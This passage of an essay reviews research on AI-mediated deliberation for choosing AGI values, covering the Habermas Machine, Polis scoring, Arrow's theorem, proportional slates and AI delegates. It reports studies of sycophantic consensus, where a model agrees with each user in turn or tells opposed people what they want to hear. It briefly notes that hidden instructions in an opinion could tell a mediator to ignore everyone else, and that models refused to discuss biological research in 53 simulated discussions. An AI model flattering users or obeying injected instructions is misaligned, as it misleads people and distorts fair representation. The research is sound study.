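Waves also tested deliberation without a human facilitator. A trained facilitator led the small groups for part of the time, and for the rest participants mostly ran the discussion themselves while software nudged people who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they'd had opportunities to share their ideas in these sessions, but in a group of 41 that leaves roughly three to seven people who did not say so. One participant noticed that two others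 "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous.

Several people also found the self-run discussions too long, although they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Demos concludes that the evidence on removing human facilitators is still inconclusive. This result is less favourable than the one from Finland, perhaps because the software and preparation differed. In Camden, people received nudges when it was time to speak, but a good facilitator also asks a nervous person a question that she can answer.

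The organisers made part of each session audio only because they wondered whether people would speak more freely if they couldn't be seen. It didn't seem to help much. Several participants would have preferred to see one another, and Demos thinks starting with video was crucial because people could then remember who was talking. This was one small trial, but it suggests that an online discussion can keep some of the human contact Sætra values if the designers plan for it.

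### Would outsiders accept a machine's compromise?

Even if a mixed design works well for participants, other people may distrust the result because an AI helped produce it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or resist an algorithm's output even when it is demonstrably better than a human's. Tessler and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and others that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People might doubt that an AI mediator's group statement is impartial, or refuse to accept the outcome.

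Sætra, like Cohen and Kugelberg, worries about the opposite reaction, in which participants examine the machine's statements less critically because the statements seem unbiased. Both reactions could occur in the same project. A participant who has seen a fair summary of her opinion may trust the machine too much, while an outsider who first hears about the machine when it misrepresents someone may reject everything it has written. People who dislike the result also have a reason to blame the machine.

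Tessler and colleagues propose explaining how the mediator works, showing participants its predictions of their preferences, and letting them correct its mistakes. This could help participants, but outsiders have no predictions to correct. A more promising suggestion for outsiders is to have a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. If the facilitator publicly takes responsibility for the text, outsiders have someone to question. But the facilitator's own opinions might then influence the text, and avoiding that was one reason for using a machine.

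Researchers could measure the effect by giving three groups of outsiders the same recommendation with different accounts of its origin. They would tell one group that a citizens' assembly wrote it, another that an assembly approved an AI's draft, and the third that an AI combined people's private opinions. If acceptance were lower only in the third group, people would be objecting to the lack of human discussion more than to the AI. If it were also lower for the approved draft, even a well-run assembly that used AI would struggle to persuade the public to accept its values for an AGI.

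## Can groups with opposed values agree on anything that would guide an AGI?

A mediator that looks for wide support can find it by pleasing the larger camp. Suppose that 900 people think an AGI should obey a heart patient who cancels his prescriptions, and 100 think it should keep him alive. If 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second accept a statement, it has 82% support overall, but nearly all of it comes from the first camp. Some tools for large discussions therefore look for statements that people in opposing camps accept, an approach called bridging.

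### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is an open-source website for large discussions, which the Taiwanese government and others have used to consult the public. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, but they cannot reply to one another. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns the votes into a map of opinion:

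1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times and fills each gap with the statement's average vote.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
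3. It sorts the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, and multiplies these shares together.

The estimate for one group is

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted yet, and they hardly matter in a large group. If everyone in the two camps votes, the results are:

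| Statement | Camp of 900 | Camp of 100 | Overall support | Product of the shares | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.097 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.359 |

The second statement scores almost four times as high, although 220 fewer people accept it. Multiplication gives a small camp as much weight as a large one, and a statement that any camp firmly rejects gets a low score.

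A stricter rule would judge each statement by its support in the least favourable camp, which can change the ranking. If all of one camp and 40% of the other accept a third statement, its product is 0.40, so it beats the second statement. Under the stricter rule it loses, 40% to 60%. Bakker and colleagues faced the same moral choice between the Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian functions, but their scores belonged to individuals instead of camps.

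The method worked well in a dispute over whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. Small and colleagues excluded people who had cast too few votes, and Polis sorted the remaining 1,238 participants into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Agreement also depended on how statements were worded. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that the taxi service could improve.

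The score depends on how participants are grouped. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and questions whether the clustering method suits this purpose. In the Uber discussion, the two dimensions of the map captured about 28% of the variation in the votes. If the map places two opposed camps in one group, the larger camp's votes can again outweigh the smaller camp's. Individual votes also matter more in small discussions. In December 2024, Polis divided 104 people who voted on AI regulation in Taiwan into five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). The groups averaged about 21 members, so one person could move a typical group's rate of agreement by almost five percentage points.

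### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Uber's supporters and opponents could compromise on insurance without giving up much. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find agreement between Israelis and Palestinians during a war. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, between April and July 2024. About 100 people took part in separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 120 then took part in a joint dialogue.

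Participants wrote anonymous statements and voted on some of one another's, and software predicted the votes they had not cast. The organisers then selected statements in two ways. They took those with the highest support in the least favourable group, and added others that did well under a formula from Community Notes, the feature that lets users of the social network X add context to posts. In simplified form, the formula is

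predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

Here μ is everyone's general tendency to agree, and i_p is how much more or less readily person p agrees than average. The terms f_p and f_s place the person and the statement on the main line of conflict, so their product is large when both are far from the center on the same side. The term i_s is the statement's appeal to people on either side. The formula gives each person a position on a scale, so it doesn't have to divide people into groups before scoring a statement, as Polis does.

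OpenAI's GPT-4 condensed the selected statements into a short list and kept the participants' own words where it could. Konya and colleagues estimate that this took a few hours, compared with the months that negotiators can spend on such a text. Reviewers from all sides checked the list, and the participants voted on it themselves, with no predicted votes. Ten statements came out of the joint dialogue, including these six:

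| Statement | Agreement in the least favourable group |
|---|---|
| Recognise the right of self-determination for both peoples | 96% |
| Create a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

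These are high figures for people on opposite sides of a war, and at the time many people doubted that even peacebuilders could hold a constructive joint dialogue. But all the participants already worked for peace and had chosen to join, and Konya and colleagues warn that the results do not represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. They also had no control group, so it is unclear whether the process brought people closer or uncovered agreement that already existed. They published only a selection of the results, mostly points of common ground, so readers cannot see where the participants failed to agree.

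The participants belonged to opposed peoples, but their values were not clearly opposed. In their separate dialogues, all three groups said they valued peace, equality and human life. By contrast, people who argue about the heart patient may be neighbours who vote for the same party and still disagree about whether a machine may ever overrule a competent adult.

One episode does bear on disputes about values. The Israeli Jewish group said that nobody should justify the attack of October 7th, 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this, some feared that it would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. They talked it through and agreed that people could explain what had caused the attack but not call it morally right. Participants could then raise a painful subject without seeming to defend the attack.

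### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose that a mediator has found several statements with support in every camp, and the camps rank them differently. Arrow's theorem limits what any method of combining the rankings can do. It applies when there are at least three options, and it lists conditions that a reasonable method should meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people have.
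- Consistency: it produces a complete group ranking with no circles.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets all of these conditions. This holds however intelligent the mediator is, so an AGI mediator would also have to give up one of them.

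The Habermas Machine's Schulze method does not satisfy independence, so a losing draft can change which of the other drafts wins. In the earlier example with nine people, "never override" won. If the machine had not drafted the one-day delay, "always override" would have won by five votes to four.

But the theorem proves only that every method fails for *some* set of rankings, and a particular group may not have such rankings. If discussion leads people to see the options as points on one scale, as in the earlier example of meta-consensus, majority voting can work. The theorem also applies only to methods that combine rankings, not to those that combine scores.

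A mediator has another way out, because it can write new options. Take the three equal groups whose preferences formed a circle, and suppose that the mediator adds the earlier compromise, a "doctor" rule under which only the patient's doctor may ask for a delay. The groups might rank the four rules like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Doctor | Delay | Always |
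| B | Doctor | Delay | Always | Never |
| C | Always | Doctor | Never | Delay |

Two of the three groups prefer the doctor rule to "never", two prefer it to "always", and all three prefer it to "delay". The other three rules still beat one another in a circle, but this no longer matters because the doctor rule beats each of them.

Suppose the mediator then adds an "opt-out" rule, under which the AGI overrides patients in serious danger unless they have signed a refusal in advance. Group A prefers this to the doctor rule because it lets the patient decide, and group C prefers it because the AGI will usually intervene. Group B dislikes it because nobody checks whether the patient still means what he signed, and ranks it just above "never". If A and C each rank it second, the group's preferences form a circle again, because opt-out beats the doctor rule, the doctor rule beats "always", and "always"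 beats opt-out, each by two groups to one.

So a new option can end a deadlock, but there may be no option that ends it for good. The outcome may also depend on when the mediator stops writing drafts. A group that wants to keep control of the result could fix the number of drafts in advance, or let any member add one.

### Agreement that settles nothing

A mediator can avoid these problems by writing a statement so vague that every group ranks it first. "An AGI should respect human dignity" would probably work. Group A thinks respecting the heart patient's dignity means obeying him, group C thinks it means refusing to help him die, and group B thinks it means making sure he is all right before doing either. All three can sincerely endorse the statement, but the AGI still couldn't determine from it whether to cancel the prescriptions.

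Konya and colleagues acknowledge that people on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements, so bridging may favour such statements if it looks only at agreement. Their results partly fit this. The statement about human dignity had 93% support in the group that favoured it least, and participants ranked it first among the five messages to people in the region. The demand to end the occupation, which names something a government would have to do, had the lowest support of the ten statements.

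However, specific statements can also win broad support. A demand for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages had 92% support. Participants in the Uber discussion agreed on insurance although they disagreed about the broader question of whether Uber was regulated enough. People sometimes agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about the principle, so a mediator that has failed to find a common principle could try asking about cases.

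A precise statement may still not matter much. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a meaningful consensus needs high approval on the parts of a discussion that people find important, because the points with the widest approval may be less relevant. For example, everyone might agree that an AGI should confirm the spelling of a drug's name before cancelling it. Polis recorded only whether people agreed with a statement, but in 2021 Small and colleagues were planning to let participants mark statements as important. The Israeli and Palestinian participants ranked their statements as well as voting on them, which partly solves the problem. They ranked the ceasefire and hostage release far ahead of the other four demands to world leaders.

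Designers can also reward precision directly. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for practising consensus-finding, in which students write a policy and see how many of 90 interviewed people would probably support it. A language model predicts each person's support from the interviews, and its predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time. The researchers graded the students' final texts partly on whether they were specific enough to act on. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the interviewees' reasons wrote texts that acknowledged more points of view. Guidance for an AGI would also have to settle what to do about those views.

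Organisers could test agreement more directly for an AGI. After a group has agreed on a statement, they could give its members 20 cases, including the heart patient's, and ask each member what the statement requires. If the three groups give the same answers, they have agreed on a rule, but if each group finds its original position in the text, they have agreed only on its wording. The organisers could also put the same cases to the AI system and check whether its answers match what the members thought they had agreed to.

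### Should the conflict stay visible?

Some critics object to seeking consensus even when the result is precise. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is a leading defender of agonism, the view that conflict over values is a permanent part of democratic politics. On this view, a consensus always leaves someone out, and calling it rational makes the exclusion harder to challenge. Agonists think democracy should treat opponents as legitimate adversaries and let their conflict continue.

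Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, applies this kind of argument to AI. She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values, such as liberty and equality, cannot be fully reconciled. If he was right, democracy can only manage the conflict, by letting the losers keep their standing and try again. Wichers objects that the designers of the Habermas Machine chose agreement as the goal before anyone had deliberated. People who lose out to an algorithm may have nobody to oppose, unlike people who lose an election, who know who beat them and when they can vote again.

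She prefers tools that feed into political conflict. Before a Japanese election in 2026, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to explain its proposals and collected more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. The party then had to decide which concerns to represent, and voters could punish it for its choice.

Participants can endorse a statement that fairly reports a disagreement, as Tessler and colleagues point out, so Wichers goes too far when she says that the Habermas Machine treats non-agreement as a failure. Her objection is stronger when applied to how people use the result. If developers read only the winning statement and build an AGI to follow it, they may never learn how much opposition there was to it.

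An AI system can also create an appearance of agreement by telling people what they want to hear. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this follows from training language models on human approval, because people often reward answers that agree with them. A model might express every reasonable view somewhere in its millions of conversations and still agree with each user in turn. No single user would then meet any resistance. They call the result sycophantic consensus, and ask for three habits that would prevent it:

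- Scoping: the model marks a view as one among several reasonable ones.
- Signalling: it points out a conflict of values instead of smoothing it over.
- Repair: it changes its position when someone gives it a reason, and not because the user insists or is annoyed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow the user's view on contested questions and scored poorly on repair in a small test, with 198 cases for Claude and 100 for GPT-4o. Newer models may do better. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the repair score also depends on someone's judgment of which revisions are principled.

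That research covered conversations with one user, but the danger may be greater when a mediator hears each person privately. It could tell a woman who wants the heart patient protected that dignity means protection, and tell a man who wants the patient's wishes followed that dignity means choice. Both would approve the statement about dignity, each believing the other had come to agree with them. They would discover the mistake if they talked to each other briefly.

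In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) give up agreement as a goal for the hardest disputes. They call a disagreement radical when, among other things, it persists under good conditions for dialogue, threatens people's sense of who they are, and extends to what counts as evidence. Such disputes often have no principled middle ground, because each side has a coherent moral view. They therefore question studies that count a move toward the middle of a scale as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or too deferential to it.

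Their prototype, CONSIDER, is a chatbot that presents one person with a serious opposing view. It follows John Stuart Mill's argument that an opposing view is worth hearing even if it is wrong, because answering it helps people understand their own. After using it, someone who thinks an AGI must never override a patient might still think so and be able to say why this should apply to a man in despair. This helps that person, but the group still has as many positions as before.

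Experiments could help settle whether the override question is radical in this sense. People can also reach a decision on a radical disagreement without converging. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give abortion as an example of radical disagreement, and Ireland's assembly made a specific recommendation on it by majority vote.

### What could an AGI act on?

Defenders of deliberation can accept much of this and ask for less than full agreement. One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which the camps accept the same principle for their own reasons. The separate dialogues among Israeli Jews and among Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza suggest where to look for one. Each group listed acts it would not accept from the other side and acts it would not commit itself. Each side's three main demands roughly matched limits the other side had set for itself. For example, Palestinians would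 not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

People who disagree about the heart patient might likewise agree that an AGI must not lie to him about his pills, force them on him, or secretly ignore his order. An AGI could follow these specific limits, and they would rule out some of the worst things a badly designed system might do. But they would still allow the AGI either to obey the man at once or to wait a day openly.

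Meta-consensus is a weaker form of agreement, such as agreement that the process was fair. A University of Notre Dame article on peacebuilding describes one test for it, which the researcher Jonathan Stray calls maximum equal approval. An AI's answer passes if people on opposing sides agree that it represented them fairly, even though they still disagree with each other. The statement about dignity would fail this test if each side learned how the other read it. The test is a good standard for a mediator, or for an AGI asked to explain the controversy. An AGI that has to process the man's order needs more agreement than this, unless the camps also agree on who should decide. If they all accept that his doctor should, the AGI can act even though nobody has changed their mind about the principle.

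The other possibility is to let the AI's behaviour vary. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argues that people should be able to customise AI systems within shared guardrails. One country's health service could have the AGI obey patients at once and another's could have it wait a day, while both forbid it to lie or use force. Of the three proposals, only this one specifies what the AGI should do with the prescriptions when the camps disagree about both the principle and who should decide.

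There is some reason to think people would use this freedom. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. Developers can also keep disagreement in the training data instead of averaging it away. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on human ratings and found that preserving the raters' disagreements reduced toxic output by about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Toxic language is a much narrower matter than life and death, so this shows only that disagreement need not make training data less useful.

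Variation also creates problems. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that offering many outputs is not enough, and that the communities affected should help define the criteria by which people judge a system. Otherwise a developer in one country decides the options and everyone else can only choose among them. Communities also contain dissenters. If the heart patient lives in a region that voted for "always override", a majority still overrules him, although it is a more local one. A region could let individuals set their own rule, but that would in effect adopt group A's position.

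The camps also have to agree on where the shared limits end and local choice begins. Group A may say that nobody's AGI should ever override a competent adult, just as nobody's AGI should torture one, while group C thinks each group should decide this for its own AGI. Their original disagreement then becomes one about whether the rule should be shared or local. This may be easier to resolve, since each camp can at least apply its own rule to its own AGI.

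Some rules have to be the same everywhere. If an AGI in one country will help design a dangerous virus, people in every other country are exposed to it. People may widely agree to prohibit such help, but where they don't, someone has to decide by a vote or another method that leaves a losing side. The agonists' point about losing applies here. A third of Irish voters opposed the change to the constitution, and they can campaign to reverse it. People who lose a vote about an AGI would need a comparable right, so developers would have to keep the system's values open to change after building it.

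## Does everyone keep equal influence when an AI mediates?

Every member of a Habermas Machine group gets five minutes to write and an equal vote on the final drafts. Before that vote, the machine writes the drafts and predicts how each member would rank them. It may do this better for some members than for others, so their influence can still be unequal.

One wrong prediction by the model can change the result. In the earlier example of the Schulze method, two members wanted the AGI never to override the heart patient, two wanted it always to override him when serious harm was likely, and one wanted a day's delay. The delay won because it beat each of the other rules by three votes to two. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one member who favours "always" would rank "never" first, the delay second and "always" last. "Never" would then beat the delay by three votes to two in the simulated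 election, and the members may not get to vote on the delay.

### Who takes part, and how they write

What an AI mediator does depends on both the people who deliberate and the people whose ratings trained it. Tessler and colleagues report that the people who trained the Habermas Machine were reasonably representative of the UK, except that too few were over 65, which could matter in a discussion about heart patients. The machine worked about as well with a representative sample, which suggests that it can tolerate some gaps in its training data. But an average can hide poor results for a small subgroup, and Tessler and colleagues say that researchers still need to test subgroups separately.

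People who write in an official style may also have an advantage. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) considers a city council that uses a language model to summarise comments on a building plan. Such models typically learn to summarise from news articles and government reports, so they may misinterpret or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups. For example, a model may make more use of a comment about "inadequate safeguards for vulnerable patients" than one that says "my da stopped his tablets and nobody rang", even though both give much the same reason.

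Tessler and colleagues similarly warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. They cite research from 2024, which may not apply to current models. The concern is plausible, but neither paper measures how much influence anyone loses this way in a deliberation.

### Does the model predict everyone equally well?

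There is better evidence about unequal predictions. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two language models profiles of real American voters and asked how each person had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The profiles stated race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, which is much smaller and older.

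For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3.1 points off. Its errors for some groups were much larger:

| Group | Error in Claude's estimate of the Democratic share, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Men | 10.6 points too low |
| Women | 3.5 points too high |
| People with at most a high-school education | 10.8 points too low |
| Native American voters (only 89 people) | 13.5 points too high |
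| Black voters | Within 1 point |

Claude exaggerated real differences between groups, and it predicted a gap between men and women more than three times as large as the true one. These errors push a whole group's predicted votes in one direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out across many people.

Qi and colleagues tried several ways to correct this. Asking the model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, since Claude gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling the model not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community made things worse, raising Claude's error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

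Hiding personal characteristics from a model does not always make it fairer. Removing gender from the profiles reduced Claude's largest error for a gender group by 42%, and removing education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64%. But when race was removed, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

A mediator that reads people's own opinions should represent them better than one that sees only a profile. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which models given more personal context predicted individuals' answers more accurately and showed less bias. But some inequality may remain. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that six models all predicted the policy choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. If a reward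 model had the same fault, the simulated election would record a liberal's vote more accurately than a conservative's.

Elected representatives also misjudge what people want, so a fair comparison should include them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes an EU-funded project in which six language models all predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone agrees with their own party's policies.

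### Which views go missing?

Accurate predictions cannot help someone whose view is missing from every draft. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether language models leave out minority opinions when they summarise. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 summarised the opinions, and a smaller model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

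Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the disadvantage is small but probably real.

The people with unusual opinions and the people who thought of themselves as a minority overlapped by less than 10%. Someone can hold a rare view without knowing it, and may not notice that a summary has left it out.

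The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the scoring model's scores correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48). Summarising is also a different task from mediation, where the Habermas Machine's first drafts gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their share of the group.

### A slate instead of one statement

A mediator that may publish only one statement must often disappoint somebody. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes publishing a slate, a short list of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants. A language model writes the statements and predicts how well each one captures each person's view.

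The slate comes with a guarantee of proportional representation. If it has five statements, any fifth of the participants who agree on a position have a claim to one of them, and the slate must not ignore them all. Fish and colleagues call this balanced justified representation. Formally, there are n people and k statements, and uᵢ(α) is how well statement α captures the view of person i. A slate meets the guarantee if it is possible to match every person to one statement, with equal numbers matched to each (up to rounding), so that no group S, statement α and score θ satisfy all three of these conditions:

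- S contains at least n/k people.
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, where ω(i) is the statement matched to person i.

Suppose ten people discuss the heart patient. Six favour "never override", two favour a delay and two favour "always override". Each gives a 6 to any statement of their own position and a 0 to the others. With five statements, n/k is 2, so even the two-person camps are large enough to claim a statement. A slate with three versions of "never", one "delay" and one "always" meets the guarantee, because everyone can be matched to a statement they give a 6. If all five statements were versions of "never", the slate would fail the guarantee, because the two people who favour "always" would give every statement a 0.

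If the mediator writes only one statement, n/k is 10, so only all ten people together have a claim. The statement can then be "never override", and the other four people have no grounds for complaint. A slate of several statements therefore protects minorities better than a single statement.

The protection still covers only groups that are large enough. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 residents shared an unusual view, the slate would need at least ten statements to guarantee them anything. The guarantee also requires only that one member of a group get a good enough statement, so the others could still feel ignored.

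Matching equal numbers of people to each statement keeps the slate from misleading readers about how common each view is. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), illustrates the problem with a slate that has one statement for a position and one against it, which gives the two sides equal space even if one is much larger.

Fish and colleagues build the slate in rounds. In each round, the model searches for a statement and a group of n/k remaining people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It matches the group to that statement and sets them aside before the next round.

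If a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement α at θ or higher, the process can choose α until it sets aside the first of them. If it chooses another statement instead, everyone matched to that statement must rate it at θ or higher, including that first member. So the process always matches at least one member of the group to a statement they rate at θ or higher.

This proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating perfectly. In practice, OpenAI's GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

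Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion. They collected opinions from 100 Americans and produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. They then matched another 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

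That is an impressive result on such a divisive question, but it was helped by the matching, which the researchers chose to make the average rating as high as possible. When they simply told GPT-4o to write five statements from the same opinions, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. Most of the success may therefore come from offering five statements instead of one.

A slate also leaves people with a choice to make, because the heart patient's AGI cannot follow "never", "delay" and "always" at once. A minority could lose at that stage, but if the slate served as the list of options, the mediator couldn't remove the minority's position before anyone had voted on it.

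### What does a participant gain by exaggerating?

Participants can also try to get more than their share of influence. Suppose five members score two rules from 1 to 7, and the mediator picks the rule with the higher total:

| Members | Obey at once | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6 each | 5 each |
| Two | 4 each | 5 each |
| Total | 26 | 25 |

"Obey at once" wins by a point. But if one of the two members who prefer to wait lowers her score for obeying from 4 to 1, its total falls to 23, and waiting wins because she exaggerated a mild preference. With rankings, she has already put waiting first and can't express a stronger preference, so obeying wins by three votes to two. Tessler and colleagues cite this resistance to exaggeration as a reason to prefer rankings.

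Rankings don't remove the incentive entirely when there are three or more options. In the earlier example with nine people, "never" won under the Schulze method. Three of the nine ranked the delay first, "always" second and "never" last. If those three pretend that "always" is their first choice, it beats both other rules by five votes to four, and they get their second choice instead of their last. But to plan this, they need a good idea of how the others will vote.

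Members can exaggerate more easily in writing. A member who could live with a day's delay might write that any delay is intolerable. The Habermas Machine's drafts may then move toward her position, and no voting rule can undo that. Fish and colleagues also warn that a participant could hide instructions to the language model in an opinion, such as an order to ignore everyone else. They say designers must protect the process against such attacks before anyone uses it for important decisions.

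### Delegates that speak for absent people

AI delegates could give influence to people who have no time to take part. Habermolt is a public website that tries this. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, explain how it works:

1. A delegate interviews its user and stores the answers in a text called its memory.
2. At intervals that the user sets, it joins open discussions that its memory seems to cover. Users can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about the topic.
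3. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks the candidate statements. It can also add a statement of its own.
4. The Schulze method picks the winner, and the site recalculates the result whenever a ranking changes.
5. Users can correct anything their delegate has written. A weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the site's 159 delegates had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions they wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 would mean the same content) than those they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

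Low and colleagues suggest that the language model's default view may be replacing the information the delegate has about its user. If so, only users who agree with the default keep their full influence. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views.

Users can fix such mistakes, but few do. Of 91 people whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied with what their delegate wrote, or may never have looked at it.

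Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement. Habermolt's method represented users best, while a single model told to be specific wrote the statements that were easiest to act on. This fits the worry that wide agreement favours vague wording. But the scores came from AI judges, which disagreed: one rated the specific statements more representative than an ordinary AI summary 87% of the time, and the other only 26%.

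### Which delegates get their way?

Delegates that represent people accurately can still differ in how well they argue for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated discussions of AI safety. In an early trial, delegates wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, but in all 1,000 discussions they agreed as soon as the procedure allowed. The researchers then gave them budgets to divide, so that more money for one priority would leave less for the others.

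Each discussion had five delegates, each representing a simulated person. The delegates divided a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, the priorities were requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. Another AI system drafted the budget and revised it during the discussion. The researchers started 6,000 discussions and completed 5,947. In the other 53, models refused to discuss biological research.

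Anthis and colleagues measured a person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one that person wanted. To calculate the similarity, they added up the differences between the two budgets and subtracted half the total from 100. If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

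Delegates had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferred numbers or spoke later. Delegates that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and delegates on Mistral Large had less. Whether delegates used structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions in which all the delegates ran on Google's Gemini models. The effects were similar, although the choice of model mattered less:

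| Change in the delegate | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | About 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | About 3.1 points |
| States the person's preferred numbers instead of none | 2.5 points |
| States exaggerated numbers instead of none | 2.1 points |
| Speaks last instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

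The first two figures apply the average effect to the whole range that the researchers tested. These gains are large compared with the benefit of having a delegate at all. On average, a group's final budget was only 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when that person had a delegate in the group. A very wordy delegate could therefore increase that benefit by more than half.

Habermas wanted only the better reasons to move people, and a budget fails that standard if it shifts because someone spoke last or wrote more. If more capable models also argue more successfully, people who can afford them will have more influence. Reassuringly, exaggerated numbers worked no better than honest ones, and in the main experiment they worked worse. But the same Gemini model drafted the budgets in both experiments, so some of these effects may be specific to that model.

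### What people thought of their delegates

Anthis and colleagues also ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance. It included 746 people from a sample balanced to resemble the US population. Each person tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- Direct discussion: the person talked with four AI agents that played other people.
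- Delegate: an AI agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion.
- Single AI: one AI system interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness between delegates and direct discussion could be due to chance.

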